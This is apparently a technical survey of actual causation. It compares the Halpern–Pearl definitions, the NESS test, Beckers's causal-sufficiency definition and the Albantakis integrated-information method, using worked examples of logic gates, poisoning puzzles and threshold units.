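An assassin plans to put a lethal poison in a victim's coffee but changes his mind. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote that would have neutralized the poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote didn't cause the survival, because there was no poison to counteract.

Under the original and updated versions, the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival, because if the assassin had used the poison, the victim would have survived only with the antidote. Under the modified version, the antidote is not a cause by itself, because the coffee is not poisoned and the victim would survive without it. But it is part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern thinks this "does not seem so unreasonable" but grants that intuitions may differ.

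In one example, a victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both are true. This is an OR gate with both inputs on, like the forest fire with lightning and a dropped match. People readily call the lightning a cause but resist calling the antidote one, so no adjustment to the dependence condition could match both judgments. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded from such cases, which Ned Hall and Eric Hiddleston had found, that causation must involve more than structural equations. He and Pearl had earlier let modellers dismiss some contingencies as farfetched. He now argued that no fixed list could solve the problem, because whether a contingency is reasonable depends on what actually happened.

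His solution draws on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people mentally undo an event by changing its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. Suppose someone leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually heavy traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would have avoided the delay, but people blame the traffic.

Halpern and Hitchcock turned this idea into a ranking of situations by how normal they are, in which some pairs may be incomparable. A witness counts only if the situation it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. For the lightning, the witness describes a forest with no lightning and no arsonist, which is if anything more normal than what happened, so the lightning remains a cause. For the antidote, the witness describes a poisoned cup with no antidote in it. Halpern considers this situation arguably incomparable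 with the actual one, and therefore not at least as normal, so the antidote is neither a cause nor part of one.

The ranking matters more in a variant from Hitchcock. The assassin poisons the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the victim dies, so all three versions count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival in its own right. Yet the bodyguard only neutralized a threat that his own action had triggered. The witness is a situation where the assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote. This contradicts the story, and the ranking excludes it as abnormal.

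But the witness for Suzy's throw has the same form. In it, Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's accurate rock doesn't hit the bottle even though nothing is in its way. The modified version allows no other witness, so an analyst who excluded every situation that broke an equation would have to conclude that Suzy didn't break the bottle. To get both intuitive verdicts, the analyst has to judge that an unexplained miss is normal enough and an unprovoked poisoning is not. That judgment may be right, since people often miss, but it doesn't follow from the equations.

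### Whether causation should depend on norms

The obvious objection to the ranking is that it makes causation depend on norms. "Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen according to morals, laws or a designer's intentions. For example, two OR gates may be physically identical and both have both inputs on. If the first gate's inputs are normally off and the second's are normally on, the analyst could list causes for the first gate's output and none for the second's.

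A defender can reply that the ranking doesn't change the mechanism. Two people with different rankings still agree on every equation and on what every intervention would do. They disagree only about which of the resulting dependencies should be called causes. This fits Hitchcock's suspicion that actual causation is partly subjective but rests on an objective structure. Anyone who wants to treat the lightning and the antidote differently has to add something to the equations, because the equations are the same in both cases.

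The purpose of causal judgements offers further support. Park, Yang and Icard (2026) note in *Counterfactual spaces* that one use of actual causation, which Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe have discussed, is to find suitable targets for intervention. People usually prevent accidents by correcting what went wrong rather than changing what was working properly, so it would make sense for their idea of a cause to favour abnormal events.

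This reply is convincing as an account of how people talk about causes, but it helps less with a neural network, where nobody may have an opinion about which activations are normal. In that case it seems safer to run the test without a ranking, and to add one only where normal operation can be determined from a specification or a record of past states. The analyst should then report the verdicts with and without the ranking, since any difference between them is due to the ranking.

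### The NESS test

The NESS test is a legal response to the failures of the but-for test. Hart and Honoré described it, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed and named it. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that event. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a very similar test, known as INUS, in 1965.

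The NESS test works best in cases of overdetermination. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, each fire belongs to a set of conditions that is sufficient without the other fire. So each fire is a cause by itself, and we don't need to treat it as part of a joint cause.

Preemption is harder. In an example from Wright, Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The shot should be the cause, but the poisoned tea also looks like part of a set of conditions that was enough to kill her, just as Billy's accurate throw looks sufficient to shatter the bottle. One can rule out the poison by saying it was sufficient only if Victoria was still alive when it took effect, but nothing in the test requires that condition. Halpern objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient".

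Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) shows that the HP definition gives the right answer when a victim is poisoned but shot dead before the poison takes effect, provided the model has a variable for whether the victim was alive when it took effect. This variable plays the same role as the one for whether Billy's rock hits. With "not alive" held fixed, the death depends on the shot, and nothing makes it depend on the poison. Halpern also wrote his own definition of sufficiency for the NESS test in 2008. The resulting test always identifies single events as causes, and it agreed with the HP definition on every example in Halpern and Pearl's paper.

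Pearl saw the appeal of the NESS test but thought it needed causal rather than logical sufficiency. If the output of an AND gate is on, it follows logically that input A is on, but forcing the output on would not affect A. Structural equations capture this direction of causation. Wright is sceptical of using them to define causation because he opposes counterfactual definitions. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Beckers argues that this is no reason to reject structural equations, since they can be used to state the NESS test precisely without adopting a counterfactual definition.

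### Beckers's definition from causal sufficiency

Pearl had promised to make the NESS idea precise, and Beckers complains that the later work on the HP definitions dropped this aim and concentrated on fixing counterexamples. He returns to it by asking what it could mean for some events to be causally sufficient for an outcome. He distinguishes three strengths:

- Weak sufficiency: setting those events by intervention, and touching nothing else, produces the outcome.
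- Direct sufficiency: setting those events produces the outcome whatever values all the other variables take.
- Strong sufficiency: setting those events produces the outcome through a network of intermediate events, whatever values the variables outside that network take.

Each kind of sufficiency can apply either in the actual context or in all contexts, and "necessary" can mean either that changing the candidate cause removes the sufficiency or that leaving it out does. This gives twelve definitions, some of them equivalent. Beckers proves that one of them, which uses weak sufficiency in the actual context, is the modified HP definition. The original and updated versions match none of the twelve. The modified version is therefore one way of stating the NESS test, which gives it a justification beyond its performance on puzzle cases.

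Beckers prefers strong sufficiency. His definition says that X = x causes Y = y if two conditions hold. First, X = x together with some other actual events is strongly sufficient for Y = y along some network. Second, changing X would leave a set that is no longer sufficient along that network or any part of it. Suzy's throw passes because it guarantees that her rock hits and that the bottle shatters, whatever Billy does. Billy's throw fails because it doesn't guarantee any particular route to the shattering. A definition based on weak sufficiency in all contexts would wrongly count his throw as a cause, because whenever he throws, the bottle shatters, whether his rock or Suzy's hits it.

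The main case against the modified version comes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder. They all shoot the victim at once, and any one bullet would have been enough to kill. For one gang member, the equations are X = D and Y = X ∨ D, where D is the leader's action, X is the member's action and Y is the death. The death depends on D alone, because nobody shoots without the leader. If the member had not fired, the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim. Under the modified version, the leader's action is the only cause, and the member's action is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Beckers's definition counts both actions as causes, since the member's shot was enough to kill by itself.

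Their argument assumes that responsibility requires causation, which is little help with logic gates because they have no moral responsibility. But the verdict is odd even without that assumption. If the model left out why the member fired and let the context set X, his shot would be part of a joint cause. Adding the fact that he follows orders removes his shot from the cause, although his bullet does the same thing as before.

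Beckers also tests the definitions for consistency. He keeps the loaded-gun equation, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, with A = 1 and C = 1, and varies only B's value and how B and C are connected. The table shows whether each definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause, with parts of causes counted as causes.

| Connection between B and C | Value of B | Updated HP | Modified HP | Beckers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
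| None | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B = C | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| C = B | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None | 0 | No | No | No |
| B = ¬C | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| C = ¬B | 0 | Yes | Yes | No |

On Beckers's definition, loading the gun is a cause exactly when B fires it. The original HP version is also consistent, but only because it counts loading as a cause in every row. The modified version's result is most awkward in the last row, where it counts A's loading of the gun as part of a cause even though B didn't fire and the AND gate was off. It does so because if B had fired an unloaded gun, C would have held back and the prisoner would have lived. Beckers's definition is more useful for tracing signals through a circuit.

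His definition also has drawbacks. It treats each active input of an OR gate as a full cause, so it counts the bodyguard's unneeded antidote as a full cause of the victim's survival, while the modified HP definition counts it as only part of one. It would need a normality ranking at least as much as the HP definitions do.

The definition can also count an event as a cause when no experiment would show that the effect depends on it. Beckers gives an example that works like a dial with positions 0 to 3 and a lamp that is on unless the dial is at 0. Turning off a main switch sends the dial to 0. With the main switch on, X = 1 sends the dial to 1, and X = 0 sends it to 2 or 3, depending on another switch. X = 1 counts as a cause of the lamp being on, because X = 1 and the main switch being on together guarantee a particular dial position. But flipping X never changes the lamp, whatever values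 the other variables are held at. Beckers finds it plausible either to call X = 1 a cause or to deny that it is one. Anyone who thinks a cause must make a difference will find it hard to accept X = 1 as a cause.

One example that Beckers offers as evidence for his definition doesn't support it. Five ranch hands, a₁ to a₅, vote on whether to go on a round-up. If a₁ and a₂ agree, their choice wins. If a₂ to a₅ all agree and a₁ differs, a₁'s choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. a₁ and a₂ vote for the round-up, the other three vote against, and they go. Halpern and Beckers both think that only the votes of a₁ and a₂ should be causes. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, a₁'s vote is a cause and every other vote is part of one. Beckers writes that his definition gives the intuitive answer, but it doesn't when applied to the rule as stated. With a₁ for and a₃, a₄ and a₅ against,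 they go whichever way a₂ votes. If a₃ switches sides, they might not go, because a₂ could vote against and leave a majority of three to two for staying. So on his definition too, a₃'s vote against the round-up is a cause of the round-up.

### Objections from *Counterfactual spaces*

Park and colleagues object to both the HP definitions and Beckers's. They develop a mathematical theory of counterfactuals in which the modeller chooses how much the actual world and an imagined one share. Structural equations fix this in advance. When an analyst asks what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown, the exogenous variables keep their actual values, and every equation except the one for her throw still holds. Park and colleagues argue that where these assumptions fail, the definitions are no longer justified.

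One example involves a revision class and an exam. Students who are made to attend the class have a 64% chance of passing, and students who are kept away have a 60% chance, so attendance slightly affects the result. The result also affects attendance, because no students attend if they learn that they will pass regardless. The standard acyclic model can't represent both effects, and observing ordinary students doesn't show what they would do with a guaranteed pass.

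Park and colleagues' more basic objection is that people want to know what caused the outcome in the situation that occurred, but applying the definitions shows whether the outcome would still have happened after some intervention. They argue that inferring a cause from an observation is an ill-posed problem without further assumptions about how the two are connected. They don't propose such assumptions or offer a definition of their own.

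These objections are much weaker for a deterministic circuit or a simulated agent. An engineer can rerun the system from the same starting state with the same inputs and random seed, so the experiment fixes the shared context and nobody has to assume it. The exam loop also disappears if the promise of a pass, the attendance and the result are separate variables ordered in time. The first objection still holds for noisy hardware and for people, because nobody can rerun the same occasion. Every definition has to say what "the cause" means, so critics who complain that the counterfactual reading changes the question need to supply another reading.

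In *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, Fatemi and Gowda (2024) define causation between events in systems that change over time. They object that interventions are often infeasible and that HP models tend to leave time implicit. They say an earlier event causes a later one if it raises the lowest probability that the later event could have under any future course of action, and this probability stays above its old level until the later event occurs. The variables that changed in the earlier event must also have contributed more to the rise than any other variables did to offset it. Fatemi and Gowda estimate these probabilities from data by reinforcement learning, without a causal graph. One of their motivating cases is losing a point in an Atari game, which involves nearly 30,000 variables at every time step. Not having to build a structural model is less of an advantage when the mechanism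 is already known.

### Pluralism about definitions

After two decades of definitions and counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a single correct definition. Park and colleagues cite Enno Fischer, who argues for a pluralist approach in which different concepts of actual causation coexist.

The antidote example shows why this is attractive. A security reviewer wants to know that two things each protected the victim, including the antidote. A historian explaining why he is alive today will say that nobody poisoned him. Neither is mistaken about what happened, and the modified version suits the reviewer without a ranking and the historian with one.

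Pluralism makes it easier to choose a definition after seeing its verdict. In the gang case, the member's lawyer would prefer the modified version and the prosecutor would prefer Beckers's. An analyst can guard against this by stating the purpose and the definition before running the test, and by repeating it with at least one other definition.

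## Computing all causes and effects in one state transition

The definitions of Halpern, Pearl and Beckers test a candidate cause that the analyst has already picked. In the method of Albantakis and colleagues, the analyst instead supplies a transition, which is the system's state at one time step (t−1) followed by its state at the next (t), and checks every part of the earlier state against every part of the later one. The result is the causal account of the transition.

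Each part of the system's state is an occurrence, so a system of two gates has three occurrences before the update (each gate alone, and both together) and three after it. The analyst searches separately for the effect of each earlier occurrence and the cause of each later one, and the two searches can give different answers.

### How an occurrence constrains the other time step

To find what an earlier occurrence x does to a later element Yᵢ, the analyst sets x to its actual state by intervention. The analyst then puts the remaining earlier elements, W, into each of their possible states and averages the results with equal weights:

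π(Yᵢ | x) = (1/N) × Σ_w p(Yᵢ | do(x, W = w))

N is the number of states that W can take. The result is the effect repertoire of x over Yᵢ, which gives the probability of each state of Yᵢ when only x is specified. Albantakis and colleagues call this averaging "causal marginalization". It replaces the Halpern–Pearl contingency.

For several later elements, the analyst multiplies their separate repertoires:

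π(Y | x) = ∏ᵢ π(Yᵢ | x)

Multiplying keeps out correlations that come only from shared inputs, but it also means that π is not always an ordinary probability. Suppose an OR gate and an AND gate have the same two inputs, both unspecified. OR is on with probability ¾ and AND with probability ¼, so the product gives a probability of 1/16 to the state with OR off and AND on, which no input could produce.

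The cause repertoire runs in the other direction. It uses Bayes' rule and treats all earlier states as equally likely to begin with:

π(X | yᵢ) = π(yᵢ | X) / Σ_x′ π(yᵢ | x′)

When a later occurrence includes several elements, the analyst multiplies the elements' cause repertoires and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### From repertoires to causal strength

The analyst next compares each repertoire with the unconstrained one, in which no occurrence is specified:

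effect ratio = log₂ [π(y | x) / π(y)]

cause ratio = log₂ [π(x | y) / π(x)]

Both ratios are in bits, and one bit means that the probability doubled. If the ratio is zero or negative, there is no causal link. Albantakis and colleagues prefer to say that an occurrence that lowers the probability of what followed had no effect on it, rather than a preventive one, because it raised the probability of something that didn't happen.

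A positive ratio isn't enough for a link either, because a large occurrence may owe its whole ratio to its parts. The analyst therefore cuts the occurrence into parts and gives each part its own share of the elements on the other side, with no overlap. A share may be empty, and elements that belong to no share go back to their unconstrained probabilities. The analyst tries every such partition and keeps the one that reduces the ratio least, known as the minimum information partition (MIP). The causal strength α is what even this cut destroys:

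α (effect) = log₂ [π(y | x) / π(y | x)_MIP]

α (cause) = log₂ [π(x | y) / π(x | y)_MIP]

If some cut makes no difference, the parts were working separately and the occurrence as a whole has no link of its own to that candidate. A single-element occurrence can only be cut off completely, so its α equals its ratio.

Finally, the analyst picks the candidate with the highest α as the actual cause or effect. Adding an irrelevant element to a candidate leaves α unchanged, so if two candidates tie and one contains the other, the analyst picks the smaller one. If neither contains the other, the actual cause or effect is undetermined between them. If no candidate has a positive α, the occurrence has no actual cause or effect.

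### The OR and AND gates worked by hand

In the two-gate system from the section on causal models, each gate takes the previous outputs of both gates as input. Suppose the system starts with OR on and AND off, written 10, and stays in that state. The effect ratios, in bits, are as follows.

| Occurrence at t−1 | On OR = 1 | On AND = 0 | On both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR = 1 | 0.415 | −0.585 | −0.170 |
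| AND = 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | −0.170 |
| Both together | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.830 |

With nothing specified, OR comes on after three of the four earlier states, so its unconstrained probability is ¾. If OR was on before, it comes on again whatever AND was doing, so its probability rises to 1. The top left entry is therefore log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits. By contrast, OR having been on makes it less likely that AND is off next, lowering that probability from ¾ to ½.

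The bottom row has the largest number in the table, but all three of its links fail the partition test. The joint state 10 raises the probability of 10 at the next step from 9/16 to 1. If the analyst partitions this link into OR acting on OR and AND acting on AND, the probability is still 1 × 1 = 1, so α is 0 and the two gates have no joint effect beyond their separate ones.

The cause ratios look different.

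| Occurrence at t | About OR = 1 | About AND = 0 | About both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR = 1 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 |
| AND = 0 | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three earlier states turn OR on: 10, 01 and 11. OR was on in two of them, so its probability rises from ½ to ⅔, which is again 0.415 bits. The state 10 is one of the three, so its probability rises from ¼ to ⅓, which is also 0.415 bits. The two candidates tie, and the smaller one, OR = 1, is the actual cause. By the same reasoning, AND = 0 at t−1 is the cause of AND = 0 at t.

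The joint outcome also has a cause of its own. Only 10 and 01 both turn OR on and keep AND off, so each has a probability of ½ in the joint cause repertoire. The least damaging cut traces OR only to OR and AND only to AND, which gives 10 a probability of ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9. Other cuts leave ⅓ or less. Therefore

α = log₂(0.5 / (4/9)) = log₂(9/8) = 0.17 bits

The joint outcome carries this extra information because it implies that exactly one gate was on before. OR = 1 alone implies only that at least one was on, and AND = 0 alone implies only that they weren't both on.

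Albantakis and colleagues test this interpretation on a second circuit, in which the OR gate and the AND gate have separate pairs of inputs. Each output has the same kind of cause as before, but the joint outcome has none, because splitting it in two loses no information. The 0.17 bits in the first circuit therefore come from the shared inputs, and looking only at the links between single elements wouldn't reveal this.

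The complete causal account has five links: two effects and two causes of 0.415 bits each, and the joint cause of 0.17 bits. To test the whole account in the same way, Albantakis and colleagues add up the strengths of all the links, cut the transition in the way that reduces the total least, and call the loss 𝒜. Here 𝒜 is 0.17 bits, because the cut destroys only the joint link. In a larger example, 𝒜 is 0.03 bits for the full transition but 0.83 bits for each of two groups of elements within it. An analyst could reasonably explain such a transition as two nearly separate events.

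### Four gates with the same record

The three gates that opened this report all went from inputs AB = 11 to an output of 1. Albantakis and colleagues add another that does the same, a gate that is off only when A is on and B is off. The table gives the links for each, with strengths in bits. (The equality gate's usual name is XNOR.)

| Gate | Chance that the output is on, inputs unspecified | Occurrences with an effect on the output | Actual cause of the output |
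|---|---|---|---|
| OR | ¾ | A = 1 (0.415), B = 1 (0.415) | A = 1 or B = 1, undetermined (0.415) |
| AND | ¼ | A = 1 (1), B = 1 (1), AB = 11 (1) | AB = 11 (2) |
| Equality | ½ | AB = 11 (1) | AB = 11 (1) |
| Off only for 10 | ¾ | B = 1 (0.415) | B = 1 (0.415) |

For the OR gate, either input alone guarantees the output, so each has an effect. The inputs have no effect as a pair, because the output is still guaranteed when either one is removed. The cause of the output is one of the inputs, but the mechanism does not determine which.

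For the AND gate, one active input raises the probability of an active output from ¼ to ½, and the other raises it from ½ to 1. Each input has an effect, and the pair has a further effect beyond that of either input alone. The pair is the cause of the active output, because the output is active only if both inputs were active.

But-for tests that change one input at a time give the same results for the equality gate as for the AND gate, but averaging over unspecified inputs distinguishes them. If A is on and B is unspecified, the equality gate's inputs match half the time, exactly as often as when A is unspecified too. Therefore neither A = 1 nor B = 1 has an effect by itself, but the two together do.

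In the remaining gate, B = 1 guarantees the output, while A = 1 makes it less likely. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the antidote story in which the assassin uses the poison (A = 1) and the bodyguard adds the antidote (B = 1). The antidote is the cause of the victim's survival, and the poison has no effect. They also point out that swapping the labels of A's two states turns this gate into an OR gate with one input on. The earlier case, in which the assassin changes his mind, is then an OR gate with both inputs on, so it would be undetermined whether the missing poison or the antidote caused the survival. Like the Halpern–Pearl answer, this one will not satisfy anyone who thought the antidote irrelevant in that case.

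### Effects without causes

In the AND gate, the output is the effect of A = 1, but its cause is AB = 11, not A = 1 alone. Most accounts of causation treat "x caused y" and "y was an effect of x" as the same claim. Albantakis and colleagues reject this, because the elements that an occurrence affects can differ from those that affected the outcome.

The loaded gun example shows why it is useful to distinguish actual causes from actual effects. Here D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, and the prisoner dies from C's shot after A loads a gun that B doesn't fire. If nobody's behaviour is specified, the prisoner dies in five of the eight possible cases. Specifying only that A loaded the gun raises the probability of death from ⅝ to ¾, or by 0.26 bits, so the death is an effect of loading the gun. Specifying only that C shot raises it from ⅝ to 1, or by 0.68 bits, and C's shot is the only actual cause of the death.

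It is still odd to say that loading a gun nobody fired had the prisoner's death as its effect. This result follows from treating B's choice as open while assessing A. If the analyst instead treats B's restraint as a background condition, fixed at its actual value, loading no longer has any effect. An "effect" in this sense is what an occurrence contributes on average over what the rest of the system might have done, whether or not it mattered on the occasion. Readers who want to know what brought about an outcome can look at the causes the account identifies.

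### Why the cause of a firing unit is a minimally sufficient set

A linear threshold unit, one of the simplest models of a neuron, has n on–off inputs and fires when at least k of them are on. The OR gate (k = 1) and the AND gate (k = n) are both examples. Albantakis and colleagues prove that when such a unit fires, its actual cause is a set of exactly k active inputs. This set is minimally sufficient, meaning that it guarantees the firing and no smaller part of it does.

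The proof rests on one quantity. Let q(c) be the probability that the unit fires when c inputs are on and the rest are unspecified. For a single output, Bayes' rule makes the cause ratio equal to the effect ratio, so the strength of c active inputs as a candidate cause is

α = log₂ [q(c) / q(0)]

In this example, a unit fires when at least three of its four inputs are on. Inputs A, B and C are on, and D is off.

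| Active inputs specified | Chance of firing | Strength as a candidate cause (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.68 |

Adding an active input to the set increases the strength until the set has k of them, because some state of the unspecified inputs would leave the total exactly one short of k. Once k inputs are on, firing is certain and the strength can't increase further. Including an input that is off never increases the strength and can lower it. The strength therefore first reaches its maximum at k active inputs, and the rule for ties removes every larger set. Here the cause is ABC = 111. If D had also been on, four sets of three inputs would have tied, and the cause would have been undetermined among them.

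The same probabilities determine the effects. Any set of c ≤ k active inputs has the unit's firing as its effect, with strength log₂ [q(c) / q(c−1)]. In the example, this is 0.68 bits for each single input, 0.58 for each pair and 0.42 for the three together. When a unit stays silent, the same result holds with on and off exchanged. The cause is then a set of n − k + 1 silent inputs, just enough to keep the unit below its threshold.

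A second theorem covers a single element that acts as an OR gate fed by several AND gates. When the element is on, the cause consists of all the inputs to one AND condition that was met. When it is off, the cause consists of one input that is off from each AND condition.

The definition doesn't require a cause to be sufficient for its effect, and in some systems causes aren't sufficient. Suppose a gate copies its input correctly nine times in ten. An input that is on doesn't guarantee that the output comes on, but when the output does, the input is still the cause, with a strength of 0.85 bits instead of the 1 bit it would have without noise. When the input is on but the output is off, the output's state has no cause within the model. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the cause is then either something the model leaves out or real physical noise.

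An actual cause can also be insufficient for its outcome in a system without noise, when the outcome involves several elements. In a toy image classifier with three inputs, a detector D comes on when exactly one input is on, and a detector S comes on for inputs 110 and 011. The input 001 turns D on and leaves S off. The actual cause of this joint outcome is that the middle input was off, although 000 also has its middle input off and doesn't turn D on. The full input 001 did guarantee the outcome, but it doesn't qualify as the joint cause under the procedure because any input that turns D on leaves S off anyway, so S can be cut away without loss. Albantakis and colleagues interpret the result as the strongest cause that the two detectors share. That is useful, but someone who asks why the classifier gave this output probably wants the cause of D = 1, which is the full input.

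### The five principles and where they come from

The steps of the procedure follow five principles, which Albantakis and colleagues take from integrated information theory:

- Realization: the transition must be one that the system can actually make.
- Composition: occurrences of any size can have causes and effects, and can be causes and effects.
- Information: an occurrence must raise the probability of its cause or effect.
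- Integration: it must do so beyond what its parts do separately.
- Exclusion: it has at most one cause and one effect, the one with the highest α.

In that theory, which is about consciousness, the principles began as claims about experience. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Only what exists can cause* that every conceivable experience is specific, unitary, definite and structured, and that it exists for its own subject. They require the physical basis of consciousness to have corresponding causal properties. For example, someone who sees a bedroom sees the left and right sides as one scene, so the principle of integration requires the underlying mechanism to do something that its parts wouldn't do separately. The scene also has a border and definite contents, which corresponds to the principle of exclusion.

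The principles for identifying the cause of a gate's output come from a theory of consciousness, which is an unusual source. Some depend on that theory more than others, but most have independent support.

The realization condition is undisputed and is the same as the occurrence condition in the Halpern–Pearl definitions. The integration condition is hard to drop once the analyst considers groups of elements. Without it, the pair AB = 11 would have an effect on the OR gate in addition to the effects of A and B, and adding any idle element to a working one would produce another "effect".

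One objection to composition is that joint effects are redundant. If A = 1 and B = 1 are known, the output of the AND gate follows, so listing the effect of AB = 11 adds nothing to the prediction. Albantakis and colleagues reply that a causal account should describe the mechanism, which prediction can miss. Tononi and colleagues give the example of two identical rows of dominoes that one event sets off together. The fall of a domino in one row predicts the next fall in both rows but causes only the one in its own row. The equality gate is an even stronger case for composition, because neither input has any effect by itself and an account limited to single inputs would be empty.

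The information principle is more open to dispute. Some philosophers argue that a cause needn't raise the probability of its effect. Albantakis and colleagues answer that such arguments fix the other variables in particular states, and that an occurrence should be judged "on its own merits", without fixing the others. This is a choice about what to measure. With B fixed at 1, the equality gate's output depends entirely on A, so an engineer who can't change B has good reason to call A = 1 a cause.

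### The equal weights

The averages also depend on weighting every state equally. Albantakis and colleagues argue that how often a state occurs is irrelevant to what it caused. An OR gate responds to A and B in the same way even if A is usually on and B rarely is, so the same transition in the same mechanism should always have the same causal account, whatever larger system surrounds it.

This is a good argument against weighting states by their observed frequency. It doesn't show that equal weights are neutral, because the number of states depends on how the analyst describes the elements. Suppose that B can be off, on at low voltage or on at high voltage, and that the equality gate treats both voltages as on. With equal weights, B is on with probability ⅔. Specifying A = 1 then raises the probability of a match from ½ to ⅔, so A = 1 has an effect of 0.415 bits where it had none before,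 although the gate hasn't changed. An analyst can limit the problem by merging states that no mechanism in the system distinguishes, but has to do so before the calculation.

### The case for exclusion

Exclusion is the principle that other accounts of causation reject most often, at least implicitly, because they usually allow an outcome to have several causes. Albantakis and colleagues argue that this seems harmless only because those accounts rarely take joint causes seriously. They think that once A = 1, B = 1 and AB = 11 are all candidates for the cause of an AND gate's output, it would be illogical to accept more than one, so the cause must be either the pair or one of its members.

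Albantakis and colleagues also object to counting the same causal power more than once. If eleven voters are unanimous and six votes are enough, any six voters could be called a cause. They calculate that each voter would then belong to 252 causes.

Their remaining argument is that a list of separate causes doesn't show whether each was necessary, sufficient, both or neither, which an explanation should. The older Halpern–Pearl definitions give the same list, A = 1 and B = 1, for both an OR gate and an AND gate. Under exclusion, the cause of the AND gate's output is the pair of inputs, and the cause of the OR gate's output is a single input, which matches how the gates work.

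Tononi and colleagues base exclusion on a more fundamental principle, which they call maximal existence. Among overlapping candidates for existence, the one that actually exists is the one that exists the most. They apply this principle to conscious systems, so that a brain region and half of that region don't each contain a separate mind. Choosing the cause with the highest α follows the same pattern.

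The explanatory argument is the best of these. The charge of illogicality is weaker, because A = 1 is part of AB = 11 and the two aren't rivals. People can say without contradiction that a couple lifted a table and that each of them helped to lift it. The worry about double counting also applies to the procedure itself. In the AND gate, A = 1, B = 1 and AB = 11 all have the same output as their effect, with strengths that add up to 3 bits, although the output's only cause has a strength of 2 bits. Exclusion allows this because it limits each occurrence to one effect but lets several occurrences share that effect. The principle of maximal existence will persuade only people who already accept it for minds, and even they could doubt that it applies to the causes of a gate's output.

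Exclusion also gives the least satisfying result of the four gates. The OR gate's output has one cause, either A = 1 or B = 1, but which one is undetermined, in the sense that no further fact about the circuit could settle it.

An analyst who doubts the exclusion principle can follow the same procedure up to the final choice, then report every candidate with a positive α. For the AND gate, the list of causes would be A = 1 (1 bit), B = 1 (1 bit) and AB = 11 (2 bits). This list still distinguishes the AND gate from the OR gate, where all three candidates have 0.415 bits. For a large system, though, such a list would be far too long to read, so exclusion may be easiest to defend as a rule for summarizing.

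### Whether the measure has changed

Integrated information theory has changed since 2019. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) introduced a new measure of information for the theory's account of consciousness. As *Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) explains, it multiplies the logarithm of the probability ratio by the probability itself:

p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a state given the occurrence, and q is the probability it is compared with. The factor p is called selectivity, and adding elements to a candidate cannot increase it. A larger candidate therefore scores higher than a smaller one only if it raises the ratio p/q enough to outweigh any drop in p. Under the 2019 formula, adding an irrelevant element does not lower the score, which is why the procedure needs a separate rule for ties.

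The actual-causation measure seems to have stayed the same. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, used the plain log₂(p/q), with equal weights, to measure how far a stimulus brought about the state of a model sensory system. They added a version divided by the largest possible value, which runs from 0 to 1. The configuration file for PyPhi, the software for these calculations, sets the measure for α to pointwise mutual information, another name for the 2019 formula.

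One sign of movement in the other direction is that Tononi and colleagues describe actual causation as sensitive to a tension between "expansion and dilution", so that only a few elements of a large candidate may be the actual cause. This description fits the newer measure better than the older one. They list intrinsicality as a further principle, which requires the analyst to assess causes and effects relative to the occurrence in question. However, they refer to the 2019 paper for the formal method.

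Switching measures would change verdicts as well as numbers. In the four-input unit that fires when at least three inputs are on, five input states lead to firing. All of A, B and C are on in two of them, A and B are both on in three, and A is on in four. Multiplying each candidate's 2019 strength by its probability given the firing gives these results:

| Candidate cause | Probability given firing | 2019 strength (bits) | Strength × probability |
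|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 4/5 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| AB = 11 | 3/5 | 1.26 | 0.76 |
| ABC = 111 | 2/5 | 1.68 | 0.67 |

With the weighted measure, the cause would be an undetermined pair of active inputs (AB, AC or BC), although no pair is enough to make the unit fire. The threshold-unit theorem would no longer hold. When computing a causal account with a newer version of the theory, it therefore helps to check which formula that version uses before calling the result a minimally sufficient cause.

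## Where the two methods disagree and how to choose

The modified HP definition and the Albantakis account often identify different causes in the same model. The table compares them on six cases where the inputs act directly on the outcome. Semicolons separate distinct causes, and "with" joins the parts of a joint cause.

| Case | Causes under the modified HP definition | Input states that give the outcome | Cause in the Albantakis account (bits) |
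|---|---|---|---|
| Fire that needs lightning and a match | Lightning; match | 1 of 4 | Lightning with match (2) |
| Fire that needs only one of them | Lightning with match | 3 of 4 | Lightning or match, undetermined (0.415) |
| Loaded gun | C's shot | 5 of 8 | C's shot (0.678) |
| Major and sergeant | Major's order | 4 of 9 | Major's order (1.17) |
| Three-switch lamp | B's position; C's position | 21 of 27 | B's position with C's (0.363) |
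| Ranch vote | a₁; a₂ with a₃; a₂ with a₄; a₂ with a₅ | 16 of 32 | a₁ with a₂, or a₁ with a₃, a₄ and a₅, undetermined (1) |

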